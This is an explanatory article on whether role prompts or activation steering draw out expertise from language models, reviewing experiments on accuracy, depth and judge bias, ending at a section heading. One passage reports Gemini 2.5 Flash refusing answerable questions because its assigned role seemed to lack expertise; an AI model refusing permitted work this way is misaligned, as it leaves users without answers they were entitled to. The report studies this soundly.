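# Role prompts and direct activation of internal representations as ways to elicit expertise from language models

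## What it means to draw expertise out of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its training text usually includes a good deal of textbook and journal material, so it can often answer specialist questions, but how well and in what manner it answers depends partly on how someone sets it up. Elicitation means getting a model to show knowledge or skill it already has, rather than teaching it something new. People use both role prompts and steering for this. In a role prompt, someone tells the model who it is, for example "You are a skilled cardiologist". In steering, a researcher changes the numbers the model computes while it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt.

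### From a question to a next word

Suppose someone asks a model which anticoagulant (blood-thinning drug) suits a patient with a mechanical heart valve and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots. The standard answer is warfarin, an old drug that requires regular blood tests. Doctors advise against the newer anticoagulants for patients with mechanical valves.

Before a language model processes a prompt, a small separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Patient" is probably a single token and "anticoagulant" probably several. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) compare this starting list to a definition without context. For example, "valve" gets the same numbers in a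 question about plumbing as in one about hearts.

A language model adds context to each token through a stack of processing steps called layers. In each layer, a part called attention copies information from earlier tokens, and another part transforms each token's numbers separately. In "heart valve", for example, the numbers at "valve" reflect the word "heart" after some layers. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At the word "bar", the model cannot yet distinguish the two, because the words that settle its meaning come later. A role stated before the question can therefore affect how the model represents every word of the question, while a role stated afterwards can only affect what follows it.

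A model's activations are all the numbers it computes while processing its input. They differ from its weights, which training fixes and which stay the same for every question. The activations that matter most here are those in the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and at any depth it is the sum of the token's embedding and whatever the earlier layers have written. The list may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. What a layer writes there stays unless a later layer removes it, so a change that a researcher makes halfway through the model is available to every later layer.

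After the last layer, the model turns the list of numbers at the final token into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. This makes the start of an answer especially important. Once the model has produced the first piece of "warfarin", the rest of the word is nearly certain, and the same is true if it has produced the first piece of a wrong drug's name.

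Most chat products also include a system prompt, which is text from the developer that comes before the user's first message and that the model reads as tokens like any other. Roles are very common in system prompts. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts in which over 90% contained role or identity instructions.

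### The same question by two routes

Suppose the developer of a medical chatbot writes "You are a skilled cardiologist" in the system prompt. When the model processes a user's question, attention can draw on the tokens of that sentence. This changes the activations at words in the question, such as "valve", and at the point where the answer begins, which in turn changes the next-token probabilities. The developer has changed the model's input but does not see which activations changed as a result, or by how much.

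Steering changes the model's computation directly and leaves the question and the system prompt as they are. At an intermediate layer, a researcher alters the residual stream so that it resembles the state the model enters when it plays a cardiologist, and the remaining layers work from the altered activations. The researcher usually does this with a role vector, a direction in activation space meant to represent the role. Researchers typically obtain this vector by subtracting one average of activations from another.

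Role prompts and steering both change the model's activations, but they differ partly in control and access. Anyone who can send the model text can write a role prompt, and anyone who can see the prompt can check it. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which in practice means owning the model or running an open-weight one (a model whose weights anyone can download). Sampedro Mazon and colleagues point out the drawback that a role injected through the activations leaves no trace in the prompt. They also distinguish both methods from fine-tuning, which assigns a role by further training. Fine-tuning changes the weights and needs training examples for each role, and it can teach a model new things as well as elicit what it already knows.

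### Why a role might be a direction

This kind of steering assumes there is a direction to push along. Just as two numbers specify a point on a map, a list of several thousand numbers specifies a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of the numbers, and a single weighted sum gives how far a point lies along it. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions.

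It is reasonable to expect language models to store concepts as directions in their activations. Layers read the residual stream by taking weighted sums, so a concept stored along a direction is easy for later layers to use. There is also evidence for particular concepts. Beckmann and Queloz recount how researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images. When the researchers raised its activation to ten times the normal maximum, the model's answer to a question about its physical form was that it was the bridge.

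The linear representation hypothesis remains unproven and is hard to state precisely. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, on which every concept the model uses is a direction, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version looks false because some language models arrange certain concepts, such as the days of the week, in a circle. The weak version is very hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that a given counterexample is not one of the concepts it covers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ over which representations count as the same.

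Whether a concept can be read from a model's activations also depends a good deal on how researchers define it. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello. A simple linear readout of its activations could distinguish black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", the same kind of readout reached 99%. The survey proposes tying each claim to one model, one location inside it, one precisely specified concept and one set of data. It also recommends that researchers say whether they mean that a linear formula can read the concept off the activations, or that the model actually uses the concept to produce its output. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention, because a readout can establish only that the concept is readable.

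This leaves plenty of room for doubt about a cardiologist direction. A job is a less specific concept than a bridge because it combines vocabulary, habits of reasoning, caution and facts, and a direction might capture the vocabulary without the facts. Another problem is interference between directions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains that models have far more concepts to represent than the residual stream has dimensions. The usual account (the superposition hypothesis) is that the directions overlap, so pushing along one also shifts others. Researchers try to separate overlapping concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations into many features, each of which can often be given a meaning.

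### Showing knowledge and adding it

A bare role prompt or role vector doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't store a new fact in them. Pasting a treatment guideline into the prompt is different because it gives the model the information. If the model never learned that mechanical heart valves rule out the newer anticoagulants, calling it a cardiologist won't supply that fact. Elicitation can therefore improve accuracy only if models hold correct answers that they fail to give.

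Language models do seem to hold knowledge they fail to recall, and fairly often. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which ran in the reverse direction. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without writing out their reasoning before answering. Letting them reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. The definitions widen the gap somewhat, because a model needed only one success for a fact to count as encoded but had to answer all four questions for it to count as known. Wikipedia facts are also more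 likely than most to have been in the training text, so specialist details, such as the finer points of cardiology, may be encoded less often.

Evidence from inside the model supports the same conclusion. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small open-weight models. They compared how well the model's own probabilities and a simple classifier trained on its activations ranked right answers above wrong ones. The classifier did better by 40% on average in relative terms, though the gap was 57% for one model and only 14% for another. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Some of the classifier's advantage may come from its labelled training examples, but the 9% result is hard to explain if the model had no knowledge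 of those answers.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 models the smallest nudge of all, the first token of the correct answer, and let them continue. On answers longer than one token, this fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors, whereas a random first token lowered accuracy. They took the token from the answer key, so this is a probe that nobody could use as a method, and they acknowledge that the cue also carries information about the answer. A role prompt such as "You are a skilled cardiologist" hardly narrows the options, whereas the first token of "warfarin" narrows them to a few words. So there is knowledge for elicitation to recover, but none of these experiments gives much reason to think that a role prompt recovers it.

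### Being right, sounding right and making sense

One reply to the valve question might be, "Warfarin. The newer pills aren't safe with a mechanical valve, so he'll need the regular blood tests." Another might be, "In my practice I would favour apixaban, 5 mg twice daily. It lowers the risk of both stroke and major bleeding relative to warfarin in atrial fibrillation, and it spares the patient routine monitoring; I would recheck renal function at three months." The longer reply is the dangerous one, because its evidence comes from patients without mechanical valves, yet most people would guess that the cardiologist wrote it.

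Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and only the blunt reply is correct. Role expression is how clearly an answer reads as coming from the assigned role, whether or not it is correct, and the apixaban reply is much stronger on this measure. Coherence is how fluent and internally consistent an answer is, and both replies do well.

Researchers usually measure accuracy with multiple-choice tests, which a script can mark by comparing letters. These tests are easy to run and their results are hard to dispute, but they test recognition. Calderon and colleagues found that models did no worse at picking out the answers to reverse questions from a list, although they struggled to produce those answers unaided. Multiple-choice tests also can't measure role expression, because a single letter doesn't show the manner in which a model answers. For free-text answers, researchers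 often have a second language model compare each reply with an answer key. This grading is fairly easy. Sok and colleagues report that their grader matched labels they had checked themselves on 93% of a multilingual sample, and that most of its mistakes were rejections of correct answers.

Role expression has no answer key, so the grading model uses a written rubric. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini score role expression from 0 to 3 and coherence from 0 to 100. They counted an answer as a success if it scored 3 for role expression and at least 75 for coherence, and did not break down into repeated phrases or stray characters. They asked questions from the role's own field (in-domain) and from outside it (out-of-domain), where a role naturally shows less. AxBench, a widely used test of steering, has GPT-4o rate each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction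 and for including the target concept. Jørgensen and Hansen explain that the overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall rating zero. Neither scheme checks whether the answer is true, so the apixaban reply could pass both.

Grading by another model has known weaknesses, and several of them bear directly on expertise:

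- **Tone and length.** *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a bias towards confident, authoritative answers even when they are wrong. Longer answers also tend to score higher, though this varies: in *Judging the Judges* (2026) most of the grading models favoured length while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured brevity.
- **Labels.** In *The Silent Judge* (2025), swapping the labels "Expert" and "Unknown" between two answers shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18%, against 7% for "Human" and "Unknown".
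- **Explanations.** *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that, with the image, question and answer held fixed, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted graders' judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion did.
- **Recognising a role.** Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaEval*, asked models to work out who was speaking in dialogues from novels, scripts and videos. The best managed about 69%, against 90.8% for people. Newer models may well do better.

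Role prompts tend to produce long, confident answers with ready explanations. A grader that gives one overall mark for quality can therefore give a higher mark to an answer that sounds like a cardiologist's, even if its content is no better.

Checking a model's grades against human judgment helps, but only to a degree. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, an early GPT-4 grader agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. But people share some of the same weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as models. The human checks also tend to be small. In the study by Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, one author compared 50 pairs of answers that the grader had placed on either side of the line between a 2 and a 3, and agreed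 with the grader on 77.6% of them (95% interval: 63.4% to 88.2%).

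## The case for assigning a role in the prompt

People who recommend role prompts usually give two reasons. One is that a language model has learned from many kinds of author, so naming a well-informed one in the prompt should produce more accurate answers. The other is that a few words such as "You are a skilled cardiologist" show how much depth, technical vocabulary and caution the reader wants. The experimental evidence that role prompts affect depth and vocabulary is fairly good. The evidence that they improve accuracy is much weaker, and a good deal of it comes from outdated models.

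### Kinds of author and kinds of answer

During training, a model learns to predict the next token of text, and its predictions are better if they account for who is probably writing. Articles in a cardiology journal and posts on a general web forum might both discuss blood thinners for a patient with a mechanical valve, but the articles are much more likely to recommend warfarin. A prompt that names a cardiologist should therefore raise the probability of what cardiologists write. This is called the conditioning argument because the model's probabilities are conditional on everything in the prompt.

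In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain that a chatbot's developer puts a description of the assistant before the conversation, so the most plausible continuation is the reply that someone fitting the description would give. The model can draw on many characters because its training text includes novels, biographies, interviews and newspaper articles. Shanahan and colleagues call the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. They argue that the model never commits to one character. At any moment a range of characters fits the text so far, some more probable than others, and each new sentence narrows the range.

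Their analogy is the game of twenty questions, with a chatbot as the player who chooses the object. If the user asks it to reveal the object at the end and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well, so it can't have picked one at the start. A role prompt narrows the range of characters the model might play before the user asks a question. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) applies this idea directly to role prompts, treating them as a way to make the model favour characters suited to the task.

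The argument amounts to a weighted average. If k stands for a kind of author, and the role matters only through the kind of author it suggests, then

P(answer | question, role) = Σₖ P(k | question, role) × P(answer | question, k)

A role prompt changes how much weight the model gives each kind of author, but not what each kind would write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specialists recommend warfarin 95% of the time and everyone else recommends it 50% of the time. A model that gives specialists 40% of the weight will recommend warfarin 68% of the time (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5). If the role prompt raises their weight to 90%, the model will recommend it 90.5% of the time.

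A role prompt helps less when the specialists' weight is already high, which is the main reason to doubt that the argument applies to current chatbots. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, which have only learned to continue text. Developers train commercial chatbots further to behave like helpful, knowledgeable assistants. If that training has already raised the specialists' weight to 85%, the model recommends warfarin about 88% of the time without a role, and the role prompt adds only two percentage points.

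Telling a model that it is a cardiologist may also make it draw on the wrong text. Journal articles don't open with "You are a skilled cardiologist", and the cardiologists in novels and screenplays only have to be convincing. Playing an expert doesn't supply missing facts either. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. When playing a knowledgeable assistant, it may name France as the champions, as a well-informed person would have done in 2018.

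### A role as a short brief

A role can set an answer's depth and vocabulary whether or not the model has hidden knowledge to draw out. Someone who asks about blood thinners might be a patient, a medical student or a family doctor, and the question alone often doesn't make clear which. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*, point out that the same request can get a thorough answer or a less helpful one depending only on its wording. A role settles which terms need explaining, which risks deserve a warning and how long the answer should be.

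A role can also change what an answer covers. *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, a research summary from the Wharton business school, gives the example of a compliance officer and a sales executive, roles that lead a model to flag different risks and opportunities in the same situation. *Prompt Design and Engineering* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, suggests combining several experts on a medical question, such as a clinician, a researcher and a public health specialist. It claims that the combination improves factual accuracy as well as depth, which is a much stronger claim than that roles change coverage and needs separate evidence.

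Users could instead ask for these things directly. An instruction such as "Answer in detail, for a family doctor, and mention the main risks" is nearly as short as a role prompt and much more precise. But a role has an advantage when users don't know what to ask for. A patient is unlikely to request a note on kidney function, but a cardiologist would often include one when discussing blood thinners, and a model playing a cardiologist may do the same.

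### Common practice and official advice

Role prompts are popular with developers. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues report that over 90% of system prompts assign a role, citing *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), which studied officially released prompts and prompts gathered by online communities. But the category is broad, and would presumably include "You are an AI chatbot", which gives the model no expertise to imitate.

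Role instructions also take up very little of a typical system prompt. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) used a simple keyword classifier to sort the text of 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed. About 2.9% of the classified words dealt with identity or persona, compared with 58% for tools and protocols. The classifier agreed with a reference label on only 35 of 48 test passages, but the gap is too wide for such errors to matter much.

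Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all included role prompts in their official guidance, according to Wharton. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff also note in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) that model documentation recommends expert roles, both for accuracy and for keeping the model on task. But popularity and official advice are weak evidence that role prompts work. A one-sentence role takes almost no effort to add, so it is likely to stay in a prompt even if nobody has tested it.

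### The early experiments

Much of the early experimental support came from three papers published in 2023. Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, tested GPT-3.5 on twelve sets of reasoning questions. They suspected that a single line would not immerse the model deeply enough in its role, so they built a short opening exchange in two stages:

1. They wrote a message that gave the model a role suited to the task, such as an excellent maths teacher, and usually gave the user a matching part, such as a student. They sent this message to the model several times and kept the reply that best captured the role.
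2. They placed the message and the chosen reply, unchanged, ahead of every question in the set, and then collected the model's answers.

Accuracy rose on ten of the twelve sets. On the other two it fell by 0.3 points or less, from a starting score above 97%. Kong and colleagues also compared their method with the instruction "Let's think step by step", which it beat on nine sets. Seven of the twelve sets show the pattern (accuracy in %):

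| Question set | Question alone | "Let's think step by step" | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 74.5 | 68.8 | 77.2 |
| Joining last letters of words | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
| Tracking a flipped coin | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 |

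The biggest gains came on the last three tasks, which need no expertise. For the coin task, the role was the coin itself. These were also the tasks on which GPT-3.5 wrote out its working only when something in the prompt triggered it. Kong and colleagues conclude that the role acts as an indirect cue to reason step by step. This benefit is real, but it has little to do with conditioning on a knowledgeable author, and it should shrink in models that reason step by step without being prompted to.

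AQuA is a better test of the conditioning argument, because GPT-3.5 already showed its working there. It scored 63.8% as a maths teacher, 60.2% as a mathematician, and 59.8% as either a police officer or a farmer. AQuA has 254 test questions, so the mathematician beat the police officer by a single question. Roles with no mathematical training achieved more than half of the maths teacher's gain. Adding one sentence to the opening exchange, a cheerful invitation to explore the wonders of mathematics, produced six more correct answers. The poor roles fit the conditioning argument better, as a "math rookie" scored 45.3%, well below the model with no role.

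Xu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 three worked examples and had it describe the ideal expert for each request. They put this description before the request as the role. GPT-4 then compared 500 of the resulting answers with ordinary ones, and rated the expert answer better in 48.5% of cases and the ordinary one better in 23%. The comparison used no answer key, so it measured overall appeal rather than accuracy. The expert answers were also about 28% longer (138 words on average against 108), which may have influenced the ratings.

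The descriptions also included some of the subject matter. When the request was to describe an atom, the description of the physicist already mentioned the nucleus, the electron shells and the nuclear forces, so GPT-3.5 had an outline of the answer before it began. A fixed instruction to answer as an expert in the relevant field barely changed the average length of answers.

Vaugrante and colleagues tested expert roles again in June 2024 on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, using 750 reasoning questions that they had checked by hand. Average accuracy rose by only 1%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21), and they concluded that they could not replicate the benefit. Xu and colleagues had measured preference, so this finding is weaker evidence against their result than against the claim about accuracy that others drew from it.

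Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, came closest to testing the conditioning argument. They gave Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. The prompt asked which answer the model would choose if it were an expert in that exact subject, a related subject or an unrelated one. Accuracy was highest for the exact subject and lowest for unrelated ones in all four of the test's broad fields, as the conditioning argument predicts.

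The experiment by Salewski and colleagues is less informative about whether an expert role beats no role, because their neutral comparisons were also roles (a student, an average student, a person and an average person). A model in the role of an average student might well do worse than the same model with no role.

In another experiment, they asked GPT-3.5 to describe 196 kinds of car and gave the descriptions to an image classifier, which had to match photographs to them. The classifier was right 54.9% of the time when GPT-3.5 wrote as a 20-year-old, but only about 4% of the time when it wrote as a two-year-old. So a role can affect how much of its knowledge a model includes in an answer. But a chatbot with no role doesn't answer like a two-year-old, so it has much less to gain from a better role. In Wharton's tests of six later models, the role of a toddler consistently lowered accuracy,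 while expert roles mostly made no difference.

The most favourable recent result on accuracy comes from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). They combined an expert role with an instruction to think step by step, and tested 20 models on seven sets of questions. The combination beat both the question alone and the plain step-by-step instruction in about two-thirds of cases. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy on AQuA rose from 72.4% to 80.3%.

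There are good reasons to discount this result. For each model and question set, Khan and colleagues reported only the best combination of role and wording. The best of several noisy scores tends to beat a single baseline score even if roles have no effect. They also ran no significance tests and left out reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

The largest gain may be partly a scoring error. Gemma 3 12B rose from 23% to 67% on AQuA, where each question has five options and guessing would give 20%. The same model solved about 85% of the GSM8K problems without a role, so it is very unlikely to have been guessing at algebra. The scoring script took the first suitable letter in each reply, so it may have misread many of the baseline answers.

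### More depth, less clarity

The best current evidence for role prompts concerns open-ended questions, where manner counts. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 such questions to GPT-4o mini, covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model answered each question under four conditions:

- **No role:** a neutral instruction.
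- **General expert:** a single line such as "You are an experienced cardiologist".
- **Matched role:** a fuller role prompt, which a program picked from the 38 by its similarity to the question.
- **Selected role:** a fuller role prompt, which a second model, Gemini Flash, picked from a shortlist of the most similar ones.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being told which condition had produced them. Four of the six, and the overall averages, were as follows:

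| Condition | Depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Matched role | 3.90 | 4.51 | 3.99 | 4.78 | 4.35 |
| Selected role | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

Every kind of role made the answers deeper and less clear. The selected roles raised depth by 0.285 points, a medium-sized effect (0.54 standard deviations), and lowered clarity by slightly more. Accuracy didn't improve in any condition. The overall averages barely differ, but a defender of role prompts can fairly argue that an average is the wrong test, since a family doctor might accept less clarity for more depth while a patient might prefer the opposite.

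Roles did best on questions that asked for advice, such as one from someone with three days of chest pain that got worse on the stairs. The selected roles averaged 4.403 on these questions, against 4.376 with no role. On conceptual questions, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, the model did better with no role (4.435 against 4.319). The selected roles also scored higher in medicine (4.457 against 4.394) and psychology (4.445 against 4.389), while no role was best in the other four fields. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people who want advice benefit from the caution and structure of a professional's answer. This is plausible, but the advantages are only a few hundredths of a point on a five-point scale.

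The gain in depth is larger and easier to believe. Xiao and colleagues wrote the fuller role prompts to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology, so the gain came partly from the model following instructions. This doesn't count against using a role as a brief, and even the one-line role raised depth by 0.185 points. The answers under the fuller roles were also longer, and a grader that favours length might have overrated their depth, though such a bias would less easily explain the loss of clarity. The study's main limits are that Xiao and colleagues made up the questions themselves, used no human graders, and took all the answers from one small model that is now well behind the best.

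## The case that role prompts change manner and not knowledge

Sceptics accept that a role changes how an answer reads. They doubt that it makes the answer more likely to be correct, and their argument has four steps:

1. A role prompt contains no facts that bear on the question.
2. A chatbot can usually tell from the question itself which field it belongs to.
3. A role can therefore raise accuracy only when the chatbot's ordinary answer falls short of what the model knows.
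4. Current chatbots rarely fall short in a way that a role would fix.

The first three steps are fairly safe, with some qualifications. The fourth is a claim about particular models, and only experiments can settle it.

Lennart Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, argues in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that the role shouldn't matter, because a lawyer and a doctor would name the same capital for the UK. His example doesn't prove much because the question is so easy. A lawyer probably wouldn't know which blood thinner suits a mechanical heart valve. But a model has the same weights whether it plays a lawyer or a cardiologist, so as a lawyer it still has whatever it learned about valves.

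### What a role adds to a question

A bare role such as "You are a skilled cardiologist" adds no facts, but it can help when a question is ambiguous. If someone types only "Should I replace the valve?", the role makes clear that the question is about a heart valve. Exam questions are rarely that vague, which is one reason to expect roles to help less in tests than in ordinary use. A longer description of an expert can also include facts, as the descriptions in the study by Xu and colleagues did.

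Models' internal activations provide some evidence that chatbots recognise a field without help. In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of four small open-weight models at the last token of each question, before the models had written anything. They plotted how widely the activations spread at each layer. The curves grouped by field (mathematics, biomedicine, law and humanities), and this grouping largely remained after fine-tuning.

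This evidence is weaker than it looks. The clearest separation appeared when Hipolito Garcia and colleagues added questions from specialist datasets, one for each field, so the curves may partly reflect differences in format, such as between a school maths problem and a legal citation. A model could also identify a question as medical without being able to answer it as a cardiologist would.

### Matched and mismatched experts

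Matching the role to the subject of the question made little difference to accuracy in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023). The study put 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, in 26 subjects, to nine open-weight models. It tried 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. In-domain roles, such as a lawyer for legal questions, beat out-of-domain ones by only about 0.4 percentage points. The gap should have been much larger if the models needed a role to identify the field.

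Adding a role never improved accuracy significantly over asking the question alone. Most roles made no measurable difference, and some lowered accuracy. The models came from the FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. These are all old by now, so the study is more useful as history than as a guide to current chatbots.

Zheng and colleagues also looked for the best role for each question. Accuracy rose significantly when they used the answer key to choose the role. Luck alone could produce much of this rise, so it need not mean that every question has a right role. If each of the 162 roles had an independent 2% chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one, at least one would do so 96% of the time. Without the key, most of their automatic methods for choosing a role did barely better than picking one at random, and on Qwen2.5 they did worse.

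The conclusion that the effect of a role may be largely random probably goes too far. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 roles with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" on seven models. Answers varied more across the roles than across the paraphrases for every model and dataset, and some effects carried over between models. So roles change answers more than rewording a prompt does, but they seldom make answers more accurate.

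*Playing Pretend*, a December 2025 report by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues at Wharton, used harder questions. The team gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and collected 25 answers to each question for every combination of model and prompt. Repetition matters because, as Meincke points out, a model may get a hard question right only a few times in 25 or 30 attempts. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time whatever the prompt, someone who asks once without a role and once with one has a 21% chance of seeing a wrong answer turn into a right one (0.7 × 0.3), and could easily credit the role.

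Assigning a matching expert role, such as a physics expert for physics questions, made little difference to accuracy in most of the models, although Gemini 2.0 Flash was a notable exception. Expert roles from the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy. The toddler role lowered it in four of the six models, while the effect of the layperson role varied by model.

Some of the harm from mismatched expert roles came from refusals. According to Wharton, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes declined to answer because its role lacked the expertise, although the model had the knowledge to respond. Knowledge at Wharton reports that in some cases it refused in more than 10 of 25 attempts. This fits the sceptics' view, since the role changed the model's willingness to answer but not what it knew. A test of accuracy would still record the refusals as lower accuracy. TechRadar's *Stop telling AI it's an expert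 programmer* likewise cites research in which roles shaped tone and style but added no factual capability. It also describes PRISM, a system that compares answers written with and without a role.

### From one sentence to a manual

Defenders of role prompts could object that a single sentence is too little to make a model behave like an expert. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) tested much fuller roles on a recent model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The roles came from K-Dense, which publishes free profiles of 503 scientific and engineering professions. Each profile is a manual, typically about 2,500 words long, that covers how to frame a problem, which tools to use and what tends to go wrong. The project tells its writers to cut or rewrite any sentence that would also be true of another profession, so the profiles contain much specialist information.

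Gemini answered 4,488 questions from nine tests, without tools, under five system prompts:

- **Assistant:** "You are a helpful assistant."
- **One sentence:** the opening sentence of the matching profile, such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician."
- **General guide:** a long guide to scientific rigour that names no field.
- **Unrelated profile:** a full profile of similar length from another domain.
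- **Matching profile:** the full profile for the question's field, or for the nearest field available.

A program marked the answers by fixed rules. Four of the nine tests, and the average of all nine, came out as follows (accuracy in %):

| Test | Assistant | One sentence | General guide | Unrelated profile | Matching profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 71.4 | 71.7 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
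| Humanity's Last Exam (science) | 42.1 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 42.9 | 41.3 |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 66.8 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| BioProBench (errors in lab protocols) | 70.2 | 72.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 68.9 |
| Average of all nine | 72.7 | 72.5 | 73.0 | 72.4 | 72.1 |

On average, the matching profile scored 0.6 points below the plain assistant (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2), which leaves room for only a tiny average gain. After Kassis corrected for the number of comparisons, no individual test showed a significant difference between the matching profile and any other prompt. For questions about the heart, the matching profile was a cardiologist's and the unrelated one was an earthquake engineer's. Across the whole medical test, the unrelated profiles did at least as well as the matching ones.

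Gemini also wrote 1.5 to 2.3 times as much with the profiles, including its reasoning, and each answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. With the one-sentence role, an answer cost about the same as with the plain assistant.

Kassis found one large advantage for roles, but it came from failed requests, not expertise. On SuperGPQA, provider errors caused 27.9% of first requests to fail under the plain assistant prompt, compared with 14.3% under the one-sentence role and 1.2% under the matching profile. If every failed request is counted as a wrong answer, the scores are 54.0%, 63.7% and 71.6%, so a developer who didn't check for failures would have seen the one-sentence role add almost ten points. The general guide and the unrelated profiles also avoided the failures, so the cause was presumably the length or format of the prompt.

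Profiles clearly hurt performance in a second experiment, in which Gemini worked as an agent, running programs over many turns to analyse biological data. It attempted 60 bioinformatics problems three times each and solved 46.7% with the bioinformatician profile, compared with 56.7% without it (a difference of −10.0 points, interval −16.7 to −3.3). The gap was 11.7 points in one run, 18.3 in another and zero in the third.

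Much of the loss came from attempts that hit the limit of 35 minutes or 600,000 tokens. The software sent the whole profile again on every turn, and agents with the profile hit a limit in 88 of 180 attempts, compared with 61 without it. Among the attempts that finished in the first run, the two conditions solved almost identical shares (87.9% and 87.8%), though these cover different sets of problems and so don't prove that the profile didn't harm the agent's reasoning. But the result is much better evidence that long role prompts use up an agent's time and tokens than that they make a model worse at biology.

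Kassis works for K-Dense, so he had no obvious motive to find that its profiles don't help. But his study covers only one model, set to a low level of reasoning, and the raw logs are not public.

### Models that fall short by default

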